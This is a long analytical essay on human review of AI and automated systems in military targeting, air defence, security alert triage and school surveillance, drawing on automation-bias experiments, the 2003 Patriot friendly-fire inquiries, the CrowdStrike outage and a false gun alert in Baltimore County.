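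More review time would not fix every error. Suppose that of 1,000 proposed targets, 20 are wrong, 15 because the software misread an image and 5 because a database still lists a building's former use. A reviewer who catches 80% of the misread images leaves 3 of those errors. If the reviewer checks the buildings against the same database, all 5 of the other errors remain, so 8 wrong targets get through. Doubling the review time might raise the catch rate for images to 90%, which would reduce the total to 6 or 7. The 5 database errors would remain however long the reviewer spent on them, because each proposal would still match the outdated record it was based on.

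Spending five minutes on a new photograph does more to catch such errors than spending an hour on the old file. How well a staff has checked a target should therefore be measured by how many of the people approving it looked at something the software had not used, rather than by how many approved it.

### When is it better to act than to wait?

Slow decisions and unexamined data also lead to deaths, because analysts miss every threat in footage they don't watch. Suppose 1,000 real threats are spread evenly across a set of videos, and analysts have time to watch a tenth of the footage. If they recognise 84% of the threats they see, they will find 84. A machine that detects 60% of threats but processes all the footage will find 600. It may also produce thousands of false flags, so its value depends on whether people can separate those from the real threats.

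Algorithms have sometimes detected what human screeners missed, as when one of Maven's early algorithms found someone hiding in the bushes during a US raid in Somalia. Kraus also reports larger claims by members of the Maven team. One blamed Google's withdrawal from the project for a US drone strike that killed ten civilians in Kabul in 2021, arguing that better AI on the drone's video would have saved them. Another, who had witnessed a friendly-fire attack in 2011, said an algorithm "would never have taken that shot".

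These claims may be true, but they are very hard to test, and the people making them had built the system. An algorithm might have recognised the people in Kabul as civilians, or it might have labelled them only as people and a vehicle, leaving a crew that already suspected an attack to decide whether they were civilians.

Whether to wait depends on what the wait would cost and what it would reveal. Let *p* be the chance that the object is a real threat, *a* the chance that a real threat does its harm during the wait, and *L* the number of lives lost if it does. Let *q* be the chance that the wait would expose a mistake, and *D* the number of lives a mistaken strike would take. On average, waiting costs *paL* lives and saves (1 − *p*)*qD*. It is better to act at once when the first number is larger. With invented inputs:

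| Case | *p* | *a* | *L* | *q* | *D* | Lives waiting costs | Lives waiting saves |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missile approaching a ship | 95% | 90% | 100 | 5% | 100 | 85.5 | 0.25 |
| Mobile launcher in a town | 80% | 50% | 10 | 50% | 40 | 4 | 4 |
| Building in an old database | 98% | 1% | 10 | 80% | 100 | 0.1 | 1.6 |

The staff are most certain about the building, yet it is the clearest case for waiting. The building won't move, so they lose almost nothing by checking for another day, and a new photograph would probably expose a mistake. The ship's crew facing the missile, however, would learn little by waiting a few more seconds and could be killed in that time.

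ARI's proposal makes a similar distinction. It would require at least five seconds for a human decision before an autonomous system makes a lethal attack, but would exempt time-critical defences and let operational commanders obtain waivers. Five seconds is a very low minimum, since one person could meet it for 5,000 targets in about seven hours.

The formula leaves out a great deal, including the risk of widening a war, and its result is reliable only if the estimates are accurate. On the Vincennes, officers who believed they were watching an F-14 would have entered a high value for *p* and concluded that they should fire. Their radar showed an aircraft in a steady climb, so a few seconds reading the altitude would have been unusually valuable. Frightened people may well underestimate *q*, because they cannot imagine what a check would find.

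The calculation also shows why a general promise of faster decisions is hard to evaluate. Deciding ten minutes sooner whether to strike a moving launcher may save lives, but the same ten minutes have little military value when the target is a headquarters that has stood in the same place for years, unless the targeting staff use the time for something else.

### More strikes without more errors

A force that attacks more targets can kill more civilians even if it makes no more mistakes per strike. Bot Mutiny gives rough figures for Somalia, where the monitoring group Airwars counted 64 alleged US strikes in the two years before Maven arrived in December 2017 and 153 in the two years after. The minimum number of civilian deaths rose from 25 to 79.

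If deaths per strike had stayed the same, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians. So about 35 of the 54 additional deaths, or nearly two-thirds, correspond to the increase in strikes, and the rest to the increase in deaths per strike. The share of strikes that reportedly killed or injured civilians also rose, from roughly one in seven to more than one in five.

These figures don't show that Maven caused the increase. Shortly before it arrived, the Trump administration had loosened the requirement of near certainty that no civilians would be harmed by strikes in parts of Somalia, and had let lower-ranking commanders approve attacks. The Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes used AI. Operators in Somalia also initially stopped using Maven, so it is unlikely to have caused the early part of the increase. Shabibi has better support for the claim that there is no evidence that Maven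 reduced harm or made targeting more accurate.

The legal scholars Yahli Shereshevsky and Yuval Shany argue that even a system that never misidentifies a target could increase destruction. Shereshevsky (2026), in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields*, explains that the laws of war forbid some attacks but never require an army to strike every lawful target. Armies have often held back for moral or practical reasons, or because they could not find or attack everything the law allowed. Software that finds targets quickly removes part of that last limit.

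Shereshevsky compares a human process that finds 100 legitimate targets a year with an AI system that finds 50 a day, or 18,250 a year. Suppose each attack killed one civilian on average and a court would consider each death proportionate to the military gain. Attacking all the targets would then kill 18,250 civilians a year instead of 100, without any errors or violations.

He says this part of his argument is theory, not an empirical finding. He also leaves open whether armies without such software would destroy less in a bitter urban war or would attack as much as human planning allowed. A longer target list could even reduce harm, because a commander who needs to strike 100 targets can choose the 100 with the fewest civilians nearby. That seems more likely when the commander has a limited aim than when the aim is to hit as much as possible.

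As one remedy, Shereshevsky and Shany consider a stricter test of proportionality for strikes that use decision-support systems. The law could presume such strikes illegal if they harmed more than a fixed number of civilians, or permit them only against high-value targets. Shereshevsky acknowledges that someone would have to define "high-value", and that the rule could encourage defenders to place more of their forces among civilians.

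The supply of targets is only one of the limits on an attack. In the first weeks of the Iran war, US forces struck about 300 targets a day, far below the 5,000 that Maven could reportedly process. Many of the 5,000 would have been duplicates, mistakes or objects not worth a missile, but the gap suggests that munitions, aircraft and commanders' choices were still limiting strikes after software had made targets much easier to find.

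## Do people notice when the machine is wrong?

People notice some of a machine's errors, mostly when they can check the evidence themselves and feel sure of what they see. In experiments on military tasks, American cadets rarely followed wrong AI advice, and Israeli personnel were warier of a targeting system than of human officers. But civilians doing a harder task usually gave in to a machine whose answers were random. None of these experiments had people spend months checking a machine that is nearly always right, which is the situation that most worries automation researchers.

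### Identifying aircraft with AI advice

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) reports the largest experiment, which tested 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants decided whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile, received advice attributed to an algorithm or a human analyst, and could then change their answer.

People with the least background in AI were slightly more likely to reject its advice. Those with a little background were the most likely to rely on it too much, and the tendency levelled off among those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn think a little knowledge makes people overconfident. That is plausible, but the study provides little evidence about real experts, because only 25 of the 9,000 participants answered both quiz questions about AI correctly.

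Kahn and colleagues gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, in May 2025. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier study who were also in their late teens or early twenties and had attended university.

Participants learned to tell the two sides' aircraft apart by the taper of the wings and the shapes of the wing tips and tail. After five practice pictures without a time limit, they had 7 or 10 seconds to judge each of ten more, with part of the aircraft obscured. In most trials they then saw a recommendation, which was right or wrong at random. A message attributed it to an AI or a human analyst, and said that the adviser either had been extensively tested or was still being tested.

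The main comparison uses only the five easier pictures. In the harder ones, an important feature was sometimes completely hidden, so nobody could check the advice by eye.

| | Cadets | Civilians |
|---|---|---|
| Trials with AI advice on easier pictures | 516 | 1,592 |
| Switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice | 20 (3.9%) | 143 (9.0%) |
| Did not switch when the AI was right | 229 (44.4%) | 718 (45.1%) |
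| Adjusted chance of following wrong advice | 8.3% | 18.2% |

The adjusted rates are about twice as high because they count only trials in which the AI was wrong. The 3.9% and 9.0% are shares of all trials with AI advice, including those in which the AI was right and nobody could make this mistake. If the AI gave wrong advice in half of the cadets' 516 trials, their 20 mistakes are 7.8% of the trials with wrong advice. The same calculation gives 18.0% for the civilians. Adjusting for age, sex, practice scores and attitudes to AI hardly changes these figures. Cadets therefore followed wrong advice about one time in twelve, and civilians almost one time in five.

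The 45% in the third row probably overstates how often people rejected correct advice. Kahn and colleagues label it algorithm aversion and conclude that both groups rejected right advice far more often than they accepted wrong advice. But their count covers every trial in which the AI was right and the person did not switch, which seems to include people who had already given the right answer. The 516 trials are about as many as the design would produce if the researchers had kept the cases in which the person already agreed with the AI. Cadets had identified 77% of the practice aircraft correctly, so most of them presumably had nothing to correct. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that their measure cannot separate distrust of the AI from confidence in one's first answer.

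The reason the cadets did better is less clear. They knew more about AI and were more sceptical of it. On balance, they disagreed that AI is more accurate than humans, while the civilians agreed. Kahn and colleagues cautiously credit military education. A simpler explanation is that the cadets were better at the task or took it more seriously. The civilians got only 52% of the practice pictures right, hardly better than guessing between two answers, and someone who is guessing loses nothing by taking advice. Adjusting for practice scores should remove some of this difference, but five pictures are a rough measure of skill or effort.

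Cadets responded about equally to AI and human advice, but they switched nearly twice as often when told that the adviser had been extensively tested. The "tested" adviser in the experiment was no more accurate than the other one, so the cadets were relying on a meaningless label, although trusting a tested adviser more is usually sensible. An armed force that exaggerates how well it has tested a system could mislead its officers in the same way.

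### Israeli personnel and a replica targeting system

*Black Box Warfare* (2026) used a more realistic task and many more military participants. Shereshevsky, Michael Gross and Ryan Shandler built a replica of a decision-support system used in targeting and tested 2,015 Israeli military personnel in two experiments. Participants were more willing to approve a strike when the intelligence came from human officers than from the system. The gap was especially large when the strike would cause high collateral damage, and disappeared when participants received more detailed information about the target.

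The researchers found no automation bias, which is good evidence against the common assumption that soldiers defer to computers. It is much weaker evidence that soldiers notice a computer's mistakes, because the experiment compared their responses to two sources of intelligence, not to right and wrong recommendations. Suppose that personnel approve 70% of the strikes that human officers propose and 60% of those that software proposes, but only half of the strikes in each group are justified. Personnel would be warier of the software than of the officers, but would still approve more of its strikes than were justified.

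A lower approval rate is not necessarily a mistake, because an officer has good reasons to want more evidence from an unfamiliar system before approving a strike that will kill civilians.

Source data can help an officer spot a bad recommendation, but it can also make one look well founded. The paper's abstract reports more thoughtful evaluation, which is encouraging. The type of detail probably matters too, since *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*, a study of uncrewed vehicles, found no benefit from displaying the machine's confidence.

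Participants who were vengeful towards the adversary, male or politically conservative tended to approve strikes more readily, according to a reader's summary of the paper's tables in a comment under Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026). This is a second-hand account of a correlation, but if it is accurate, the same recommendation gets different scrutiny depending on how angry the reviewer is.

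### Random advice about whom to kill

Participants deferred most in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024), even though the researchers had reminded them that mistakes could kill children. Each trial began with eight grey images, shown for 0.65 seconds each and marked with a symbol for enemies or civilians. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and participants had to remember which symbol it had. A robot agreed or disagreed with them at random. They then answered again and decided whether to fire a missile.

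| | Laboratory (135 people) | Online (423 people) |
|---|---|---|
| First answers that were correct | 72.1% | 65.0% |
| Answers reversed when the robot disagreed | 58.3% | 67.3% |
| Final answers that were correct when the robot disagreed | 53.8% | 41.3% |

The robot disagreed about half the time, and people almost never changed their answer when it agreed, so overall accuracy would have fallen to roughly 63% in the laboratory and 53% online. Decisions about firing the missile followed the same pattern. When the robot disagreed, more than 60% of them went against the participant's own first identification.

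The robot had told participants that it could make mistakes. Its appearance made little difference. People changed their minds in 65.1% of disagreements when the verdict appeared in a plain text box, and in 67.9% when an animated humanoid gave it. So an ordinary computer screen would probably be nearly as persuasive as a talking robot.

"Overtrust" describes the result fairly, but it is slightly harsh on the participants. In the online experiment, they rated the robot's ability at the task at 3.78 out of 5 and their own at 2.85. If those ratings had been right, switching to its answer would often have been sensible. Nobody told the participants whether their answers were correct, so they had no good way to tell that the advice was worthless. Analysts who never learn how a strike turned out have the same problem.

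Participants did show some judgement. They were less likely to change a correct answer than an incorrect one, and less likely to change their answer when they had identified civilians than when they had identified enemies. Those who kept their answer had initially rated their confidence at about 66 on a 100-point scale, compared with about 49 for those who changed it.

*People Copy the Actions of Artificial Intelligence* describes a similar effect in a security task. Participants looked at scanning results and chose which of several people was a terrorist. None of those working alone chose person C. When the researchers told participants that AI had chosen C, 35% did too, and the rest chose someone else. Those who chose C said they trusted AI and believed it did not make mistakes.

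### When is it reasonable to give way?

Much of the difference between these results may come from how sure people were of their own answers. Suppose a question has two possible answers, a person is right with probability *p*, a machine is right with probability *r*, and their errors are independent. If they disagree, the chance that the person is right is *p*(1 − *r*) / [*p*(1 − *r*) + (1 − *p*)*r*]. This exceeds one half only if *p* > *r*, so people should keep their answer when they are more reliable than the machine and otherwise switch.

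| How often the person is right | How often the machine is right | Chance the person is right when they disagree |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 60% | 40% |
| 75% | 60% | 67% |
| 90% | 75% | 75% |
| 90% | 99% | 8% |

Holbrook's participants were more accurate than they thought. Their first answers were right in 65–72% of trials, but their average confidence was only about 55 out of 100. Those online also thought the robot was better at the task than they were, which would have made deferring to it sensible if true. The West Point cadets could compare the wings and tail with a guide and were usually right in practice. This also fits Dobos and colleagues' experiment, in which labels on a video did not significantly affect Australian cadets' decisions to shoot. The researchers suggest that these cadets trusted what they could see.

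If this explanation is right, it is misleading to ask whether soldiers in general trust AI too much. An analyst may rightly overrule software about a vehicle in a clear daytime video, then follow the same software about a blurred night image an hour later because she has no other information. She depends more on the software in the second case, where its error rate is probably also higher.

### Why reliable machines hide their errors

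Highly reliable automation makes its rare errors harder to notice, partly for the reason in the last row of the table. Suppose a machine makes 10,000 decisions and is right 99% of the time, and a reviewer working independently is right 90% of the time. The reviewer will object to 90 of the machine's 100 errors but also to 990 of its 9,900 correct decisions, so only one objection in 12 will be justified. Reviewers who notice this will learn to doubt themselves, and a commander who is tired of false objections may tell them to stop. Reviewers who always defer will make fewer mistakes on average, but they will let through every machine error.

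A disagreement is therefore most useful as a reason to look for more evidence. In this example, the staff would have to investigate 1,080 objections to find 90 errors. That could be worthwhile for air strikes, but it would use up much of the time the software had saved.

People also monitor reliable machines less closely. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which reported that people made significantly more automation bias errors when automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* summarises an experiment in which people detected more of a system's failures when it was less reliable, but still fewer than people who did the job by hand. *Autopilot, Mind Wandering, and the Out of the Loop Performance Problem* links such lapses to two causes. People get worse at spotting rare, unpredictable signals the longer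 they watch for them, and operators of a system that almost never fails begin to underestimate the chance of failure.

Rarity alone makes people more likely to miss a target, as it did for people sorting images in *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026). Pooling several people's judgements usually reduced errors, but it increased misses in one test where only 10% of the images contained a target. In that test, more than half of the individual judgements of images with a target missed it, so a majority vote was even more likely to miss it. For someone reviewing a machine's output, the rare target is the machine's mistake. If three independent reviewers each have a 55% chance of missing a mistake, a majority of them will miss it 57% of the time.

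A more reliable machine can still leave fewer errors overall, even if reviewers catch a smaller share of them. Suppose that a system wrongly flags 10% of 10,000 proposed targets and reviewers catch 70% of the errors, so 300 remain. Engineers then cut the error rate to 1%, but the reviewers become less attentive and catch only 30%. They now remove only 30 errors, down from 700, but the number remaining falls from 300 to 70.

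The danger comes when the machine suddenly gets worse. If the unit moves to unfamiliar terrain and the error rate returns to 10% while reviewers still catch only 30%, they will let through 700 errors. That is more than twice as many as before the upgrade, and the unit's recent record will have given them little reason to expect it.

When a machine makes visible mistakes, people may have the opposite problem and trust it too little. *Decision-making efficiency with aided information* explains that people often expect automation to be flawless, so they underrate a useful but imperfect system. They may also keep using a bad system to save effort, even though people can do worse with an aid than without it when its reliability is below about 70–75%. Maven's users seem to have shown both reactions: some abandoned its early models, and at least one later accepted its detections without question.

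### Stakes, time, workload, repetition and command pressure

High stakes made the Israeli personnel warier of AI, but a reminder about dead children did not stop Holbrook's participants from deferring to a robot. High stakes may make people want to be careful without giving them a better way to check the machine's judgment. No lives were at risk in either study.

Senior officers also say that the stakes affect their trust. *AI, trust, and the war room* (Lushenko, 2026) reports an October 2023 survey in which officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges rated their trust in hypothetical military AI systems. The systems varied at random in features including purpose, precision, human control and expected casualties. Officers trusted AI more for gathering intelligence or protecting forces than for strikes, and more when it was precise, left people some control and followed international regulation.

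Average trust differed modestly, from 0.59 for the least precise systems to 0.70 for the most precise on a scale from 0 to 1. That gap is less than half a point on the five-point scale the officers used. The officers also knew how precise each system was, whereas a real operator may have only an old test result or a supplier's promise. Lushenko measured what officers say they would trust, and an officer who values human control may still approve a list of targets without reading it.

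Under time pressure, people probably defer to the machine more because they are less sure of their own view. Holbrook's participants saw each image and its symbol for less than a second, while the cadets had several seconds to examine an aircraft. Hou and colleagues cite experiments on time pressure that also support this explanation.

The evidence on workload is less clear. In *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, correct alerts from medical software greatly reduced prescribing errors, but people missed errors when the software gave no alert and sometimes acted on false alerts. The researchers expected complex tasks and interruptions to make these problems worse, but found no effect. An interrupted prescriber may still have far more time per decision than an analyst with thousands of detections to review, so the result doesn't rule out an effect of heavier workloads.

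The prescribing study also tested a type of automation bias that the West Point study could not, in which people fail to act because the machine gives no warning. This type may be more serious for a crew watching for incoming missiles, because a blank screen shows them no alert to question.

Repetition is perhaps the most important difference between these experiments and real work. Cadets judged ten aircraft and Holbrook's participants went through 12 trials, while a targeting analyst could review hundreds of detections in a shift. If analysts learn which of their decisions were wrong, they can learn over time where the machine tends to fail. Without that feedback, they may pick up its mistakes. *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases* found that people who had worked with a biased AI kept making its errors after they stopped using it. An analyst who learned the job from the software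 may therefore be worse at catching its errors, because they are likely to make some of the same ones.

Command pressure can produce the same outcome as automation bias, even in people without that bias. Kahn and colleagues point out that standard procedures may call for more trust in an algorithm than its accuracy warrants, and they propose testing this with teams. An officer who rejects a target may have to justify the delay to a commander, while approving it is what everyone expects. Pressure could also make officers more cautious, for example if a commander demands more checks after the unit has killed civilians.

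These differences suggest that armed forces should expect officers to trust a system too little at some times and too much at others. Officers who are new to the system, face a grave decision and can see the evidence will probably behave like the Israeli participants. After a year of good results, and with a long queue, the same officers may miss errors they would have caught earlier. A survey done when the system arrives would record only the initial low trust.

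### Options the system never displays

Even an attentive reviewer can judge only what appears on the screen. In *The Triage Trap*, Talbert (2026), a US Army Reserve officer and data scientist, argues that this problem is separate from automation bias. A biased commander sees several possible targets and gives too much weight to the one the software recommends. In the triage trap, the software has already removed the other targets, and the commander can only approve or reject the one that remains.

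Suppose software examines 50 buildings and shows a commander only the one it ranks highest. She checks it carefully, without automation bias, and correctly concludes that it is a lawful target. But another building might have served the same purpose with fewer civilians nearby, or it might have been better to watch the first building for another day. She cannot weigh these options because she doesn't know about them.

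Talbert describes an exercise in which he played on the enemy side. His team's AI was monitoring hotel cameras for a particular person, who lowered his head, put on a simple disguise and left by a side exit. The system gave that camera a low priority and promoted others with higher-confidence matches. An analyst found the man only because another sensor suggested that he had left the building and the analyst rewound the video by hand. Talbert acknowledges that one incident illustrates the problem but doesn't prove how common it is.

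People have always filtered options for their commanders too. A planning staff may consider many ideas and present three, and the commander usually doesn't hear about the rest. Software can give commanders more options, as it did in the Air Force's DASH-2 trial. But a commander can ask a human planner what he left out and why, and can learn this from software only if its designers made it keep the rejected options. If several headquarters use the same software, they may all miss the same kind of option.

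The triage trap therefore depends mainly on how an armed force designs its displays and what it asks of its staff. Talbert takes the same view. He warns about the phrase "The AI already checked that" because someone who hears it may stop examining the target and only confirm that the software has checked it.

The experiments on automation bias gave participants an aircraft, an image or a proposed strike to judge, so they cannot measure the effect of software discarding options before officers see them. Researchers could test this by giving some officers the full list of options and others only the highest-ranked one, then asking independent experts to rate their choices. Approval rates alone would not reveal the effect, because officers could rightly approve every target they see while the software discards better ones.

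## What have automated air defences, cyber defences and police alerts shown?

Air defence crews, computer security teams and some police forces already use machines that act or raise an alarm within seconds. Armed forces reveal little about the errors their targeting software makes, but official inquiries have examined several failures in these other fields in detail.

### Why missile defence has an automatic mode

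The US Patriot system, which shoots down aircraft and missiles, needs an operator's approval to fire in semi-automatic mode. In automatic mode, it fires unless an operator stops it.

An example with invented numbers shows why defenders might want the automatic mode. Suppose a radar detects a ballistic missile 90 km away, approaching at 1.5 km a second. The defenders want to hit it at least 15 km away, and their interceptor averages 1 km a second. The missile reaches the 15 km point after 50 seconds and the interceptor takes 15 seconds to get there, so the interceptor must launch within 35 seconds of detection. If the system takes 10 seconds to track and classify the missile, the crew has 25 seconds left to decide. With an aircraft flying at 250 metres a second, they would have more than four and a half minutes.

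A trained officer can probably make one decision in 25 seconds. But if ten missiles arrive five seconds apart, an officer who handles them in order can spend only 7 seconds on each. An officer who spends 15 seconds on each will be too late for the third missile.

John Hawley, a US Army psychologist with more than 35 years' experience of Patriot, accepts this argument for large missile attacks but objects to how the Army used the automatic mode. In *Patriot Wars*, Hawley (2017) recalls a contractor's engineer telling him that the mode's firing logic came from Safeguard, a 1970s system for destroying nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Commanders would have tolerated a high risk of mistakes in a nuclear war, but Patriot works at lower altitudes, where it has to tell missiles from friendly aircraft. In its first guidance, the Army told crews not to use automatic mode, but it came to rely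 on the mode after using it against Iraqi Scud missiles in 1991. Hawley warned against this reliance in an unpublished 1992 paper.

### Two friendly aircraft in 2003

Late on 22 March 2003, in the first days of the invasion of Iraq, a Patriot battery in Kuwait detected a British Tornado returning from a mission. The display marked the aircraft as a radar-homing (anti-radiation) missile flying straight at the battery. The crew sent an electronic identification query, received no reply and fired, killing both airmen.

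The British inquiry found that the Patriot crew had followed their rules of engagement. According to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), which summarises the inquiry, Patriot's criteria for identifying an anti-radiation missile covered many models from around the world and were so broad that the Tornado met them when it began its descent. The inquiry thought the criteria should have matched the weapons Iraq was known to have.

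The Tornado did not send its encrypted identification reply, most likely because of a power failure that triggered no warning in the cockpit. The battery also lacked the codes for a simpler, unencrypted signal that all coalition aircraft used. Its communications equipment was still on the way from the United States, which may have made the codes harder to get. However, if the power failure stopped every signal from the Tornado, the codes would have made no difference.

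The crew had about a minute to decide, and their training had taught them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. According to FlightGlobal, they were monitoring up to 50 tracks and their battery had successfully engaged a real missile the day before. The inquiry concluded that if they had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. But waiting would have meant risking their lives if the track was a real missile.

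Commanders then told batteries to keep their launchers on standby, so that the system could still classify targets automatically but could not fire until someone made a launcher ready. This precaution failed on 2 April. Hawley says electromagnetic interference made a false ballistic missile appear on the radar. An officer at battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready", meaning only that the batteries should prepare. But the batteries were in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired. The interceptor searched for the missile with its seeker, found a US Navy F/A-18 instead and destroyed it, killing the pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White.

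US Central Command's inquiry placed more weight on the soldiers' conduct. *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown*, an NBC story reposted by NBC News Clone, quotes the inquiry's finding that soldiers had violated the procedures for making launchers ready. Two batteries had reported an incoming missile. If the same interference affected both radars, the second report added no evidence, though it must have sounded like confirmation.

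An Army board recommended a reprimand for the officer because he had not stopped the interceptor in flight. Hawley considers this hindsight, and White's father supports that view by saying the missiles destroyed the jet in less than ten seconds. Hawley's account also suggests that a better identification signal on the F/A-18 would not have prevented the launch, because the system fired at a missile that did not exist.

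### Was automatic mode worth it?

Patriot did its main job well. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, found that Patriot engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas it was defending. Eight engagements succeeded and the ninth probably did, and none of the missiles caused damage or deaths. Commanders had worried about chemical warheads, so automatic defence may well have saved more people than the three it killed.

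The same panel judged that Patriot's largely automatic way of operating suited a heavy missile attack but not this war. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, more than 4,000 for every enemy missile. Patriot hit friendly aircraft twice, an error rate of about 0.005% per sortie. But Hawley counts only 11 engagements in all, so 18% of them hit friendly aircraft, which is a real example of the problem with low base rates.

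People could have caught these errors only if they had known enough to doubt the display. According to an Army briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), Patriot officers had trained mainly against ballistic missiles for 12 years and had lost some of the skills needed to follow everything else in the air. Major General Michael Vane asked Hawley's laboratory how to keep crews alert through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley doubts that anyone can do this reliably, and he considers an automated system with a poorly trained crew to be fully automated in practice.

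After the second accident, the Air Force barred Patriot units from firing without its specific permission, even in self-defence. Hawley points out that units often have too little time to request permission when a ballistic missile is approaching. Iraq fired no more ballistic missiles after that, so nobody learned how much the restriction would have weakened the defence against them.

### Thousands of security alerts a day

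Organisations watch their networks from security operations centres, where software raises an alert when a login, file or connection looks suspicious. TechSpective's *Your SOC Is Investigating Less Than Half Its Alerts Every Day* (2026) reports a Ponemon Institute survey in which the average organisation had 4,330 alerts a day and seven people to handle them. These teams investigated 37% of the alerts. Even if all seven people worked eight hours every day and did nothing else, they would have about two minutes for each alert they investigated.

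Crogl, which sells AI for this work, paid for that survey. Vectra AI (2026), another vendor, surveyed 1,450 practitioners. According to Techzine, they reported 2,992 alerts a day in 2025, down from 3,832 in 2024, and left 63% unaddressed. Both companies benefit from alarming numbers, but their surveys found nearly the same share of alerts that nobody examines.

Vectra's 2023 report put the number of alerts at 4,484 a day, with 67% unaddressed. If the surveys are comparable, alerts have since fallen by a third, but the number that staff dealt with also fell, from about 1,480 a day to about 1,110. Cutting alerts evidently doesn't guarantee that staff will examine more of them.

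Survey respondents in 2023 considered 83% of alerts false, so an ignored alert is not necessarily a missed attack. Analysts often have good reason to ignore a type of alert when ordinary activity on their network explains it, but an attacker can sometimes set off the same type.

### Does AI triage reduce missed attacks?

AI triage, in which software investigates alerts and decides which ones people should see, does well in tests. The agent in *SIR-Bench* (2026) missed 14 of 475 attacks but raised false alarms on 85 of 319 harmless cases. Analysts typically detect 85–90% of attacks, according to the paper, but this is a rough range from operational data, not from the same cases.

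Attacks made up 60% of that test, far more than in normal work. If only 1% of Ponemon's 4,330 daily alerts were real attacks, there would be about 43 attacks a day. Staff who investigated 37% of the alerts at random would examine 16 of those attacks. An agent with the *SIR-Bench* error rates would flag 42, along with about 1,140 false alarms. Staff would then have about 1,180 alerts to investigate, fewer than the 1,600 or so they already handle. Most of this gain would come from examining every alert, rather than from judging each one better than a person. Real analysts don't choose at random, so the true gain is probably smaller.

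Using several AI tools may not help much if they fail in the same way. *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (2026) tested five approaches on 1,247 alerts, and all five missed the same 26 attacks. One warning sign was an agent dismissing an alert without retrieving any records about it. A new design, AIDA, always retrieved some records before its final decision on an attack. It escalated 23 of the 26 attacks and missed seven attacks overall, but it was tested on the same alerts on which the earlier approaches had failed, so it still needs a test on new ones.

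More human review can also increase the number of missed attacks. In a mathematical model from *Toward Responsible AI-Augmented Cyber Defense* (2026), raising the share of alerts that analysts check from 12% to 100% cut the false-alarm rate from 12.6% to 0.7%, but also cut the detection rate from 97.1% to 88.5%. This result depends on the assumptions that analysts recognise 90% of real attacks and that their dismissals are final. Full review therefore discards a tenth of the attacks the software had found. Missile crews face the same trade-off, because a person with a veto can reject real alarms as well as false ones.

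*CORTEX* (2025) summarises earlier systems that reduced workload and missed few attacks. Still, *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026), a survey of this research, calls for tests that better represent real operations. AI triage probably reduces missed attacks where staff leave most alerts unopened, but the existing tests don't show whether it reduces successful break-ins.

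### Adjusting alerts to a submarine crew's workload

When there are too many alerts for people to review, the usual approach is to send them those that software rates riskiest. Conklin, Gao and North (2026) argue in *Platform Environment and Cognitive Load as a Cognitive Vulnerability* that this wrongly assumes a reviewer can always handle the same amount of work. Their example is a submarine technician who helps track nearby ships and plan the use of weapons while watching a security display for almost a thousand devices. A warning about a possible intruder may appear beside one about printer software, and some alerts never clear because the faults behind them came with the system.

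One proposal is to estimate the technician's workload from data the submarine already records. More than 15 nearby vessels, a torpedo in the water, or three manoeuvres in an hour would count as high load. Under high load, the software would handle more low-value alerts itself and show the technician only the most important step of a risky case. It would send more alerts to a person when outside communications are active, because an attacker could get in through them.

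The idea is sensible but untested. Conklin and colleagues present their central claim as a hypothesis that such data can predict when people review alerts badly. They recognise that crews may start approving whatever the software sends them, so they would log every hidden alert and make people review a sample. They also warn that attackers could influence the number of alerts, yet they include that number in their estimate of workload, so an intruder might try to make the crew look busy.

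### The CrowdStrike update

Some security software acts without waiting for an analyst, for example by disconnecting a suspect computer. An administrator can usually reverse this within minutes, so automation is easier to justify here than in air defence.

On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent new detection rules to Windows computers around the world. The rules called for 21 pieces of data, but the program that read them supplied only 20. When the program tried to read the missing value, it crashed the whole computer because it ran deep inside Windows. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes. Microsoft estimated that by then the update had disabled about 8.5 million computers, including many at airlines, banks and hospitals.

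An ordinary programming fault, not an AI decision, caused the crash, and CrowdStrike's checks failed to catch it. The case is an extreme example of correlated error. It is relevant because the company quickly distributed a protective measure to everyone, as it had reason to do when new attack methods spread fast.

After the update was withdrawn, technicians still had to fix many of the crashed computers individually, because these could not stay on long enough to receive the correction. At 15 minutes each, 8.5 million repairs would take more than two million hours. Sending the rules to 1% of the computers first would have exposed the fault and crashed far fewer of them, but the other 99% would have waited longer for protection.

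### The snack bag in Baltimore County

On 20 October 2025, police with guns drawn handcuffed a 16-year-old, Taki Allen, outside Kenwood High School in Maryland after an AI camera system mistook his bag of crisps for a gun. In a lawsuit described in *School's AI Surveillance System Flagged Student's Bag of Doritos as a Gun* (Simpson, 2026), the students allege that at least six police cars and eight officers came, and that the officers also handcuffed three of Allen's friends.

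The system, made by Omnilert, searches footage from the schools' existing cameras for objects that look like guns. The times below come from Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025).

| Time | What people did |
|---|---|
| 7:04 p.m. | The school system received the alert |
| 7:05–7:06 p.m. | Two school safety officials and a police department representative reviewed it and cancelled it |
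| 7:17 p.m. | The principal reported the alert to the school's police officer, who called the local precinct |
| 7:23 p.m. | The first officer arrived, expecting a suspicious person with a weapon |

According to *What is Omnilalert?* (Matthews, 2026), Omnilert's staff had reviewed the image before forwarding it. According to the lawsuit, the software had put the probability of a gun at 90%. The staff review missed the error, but a second human check caught it within two minutes.

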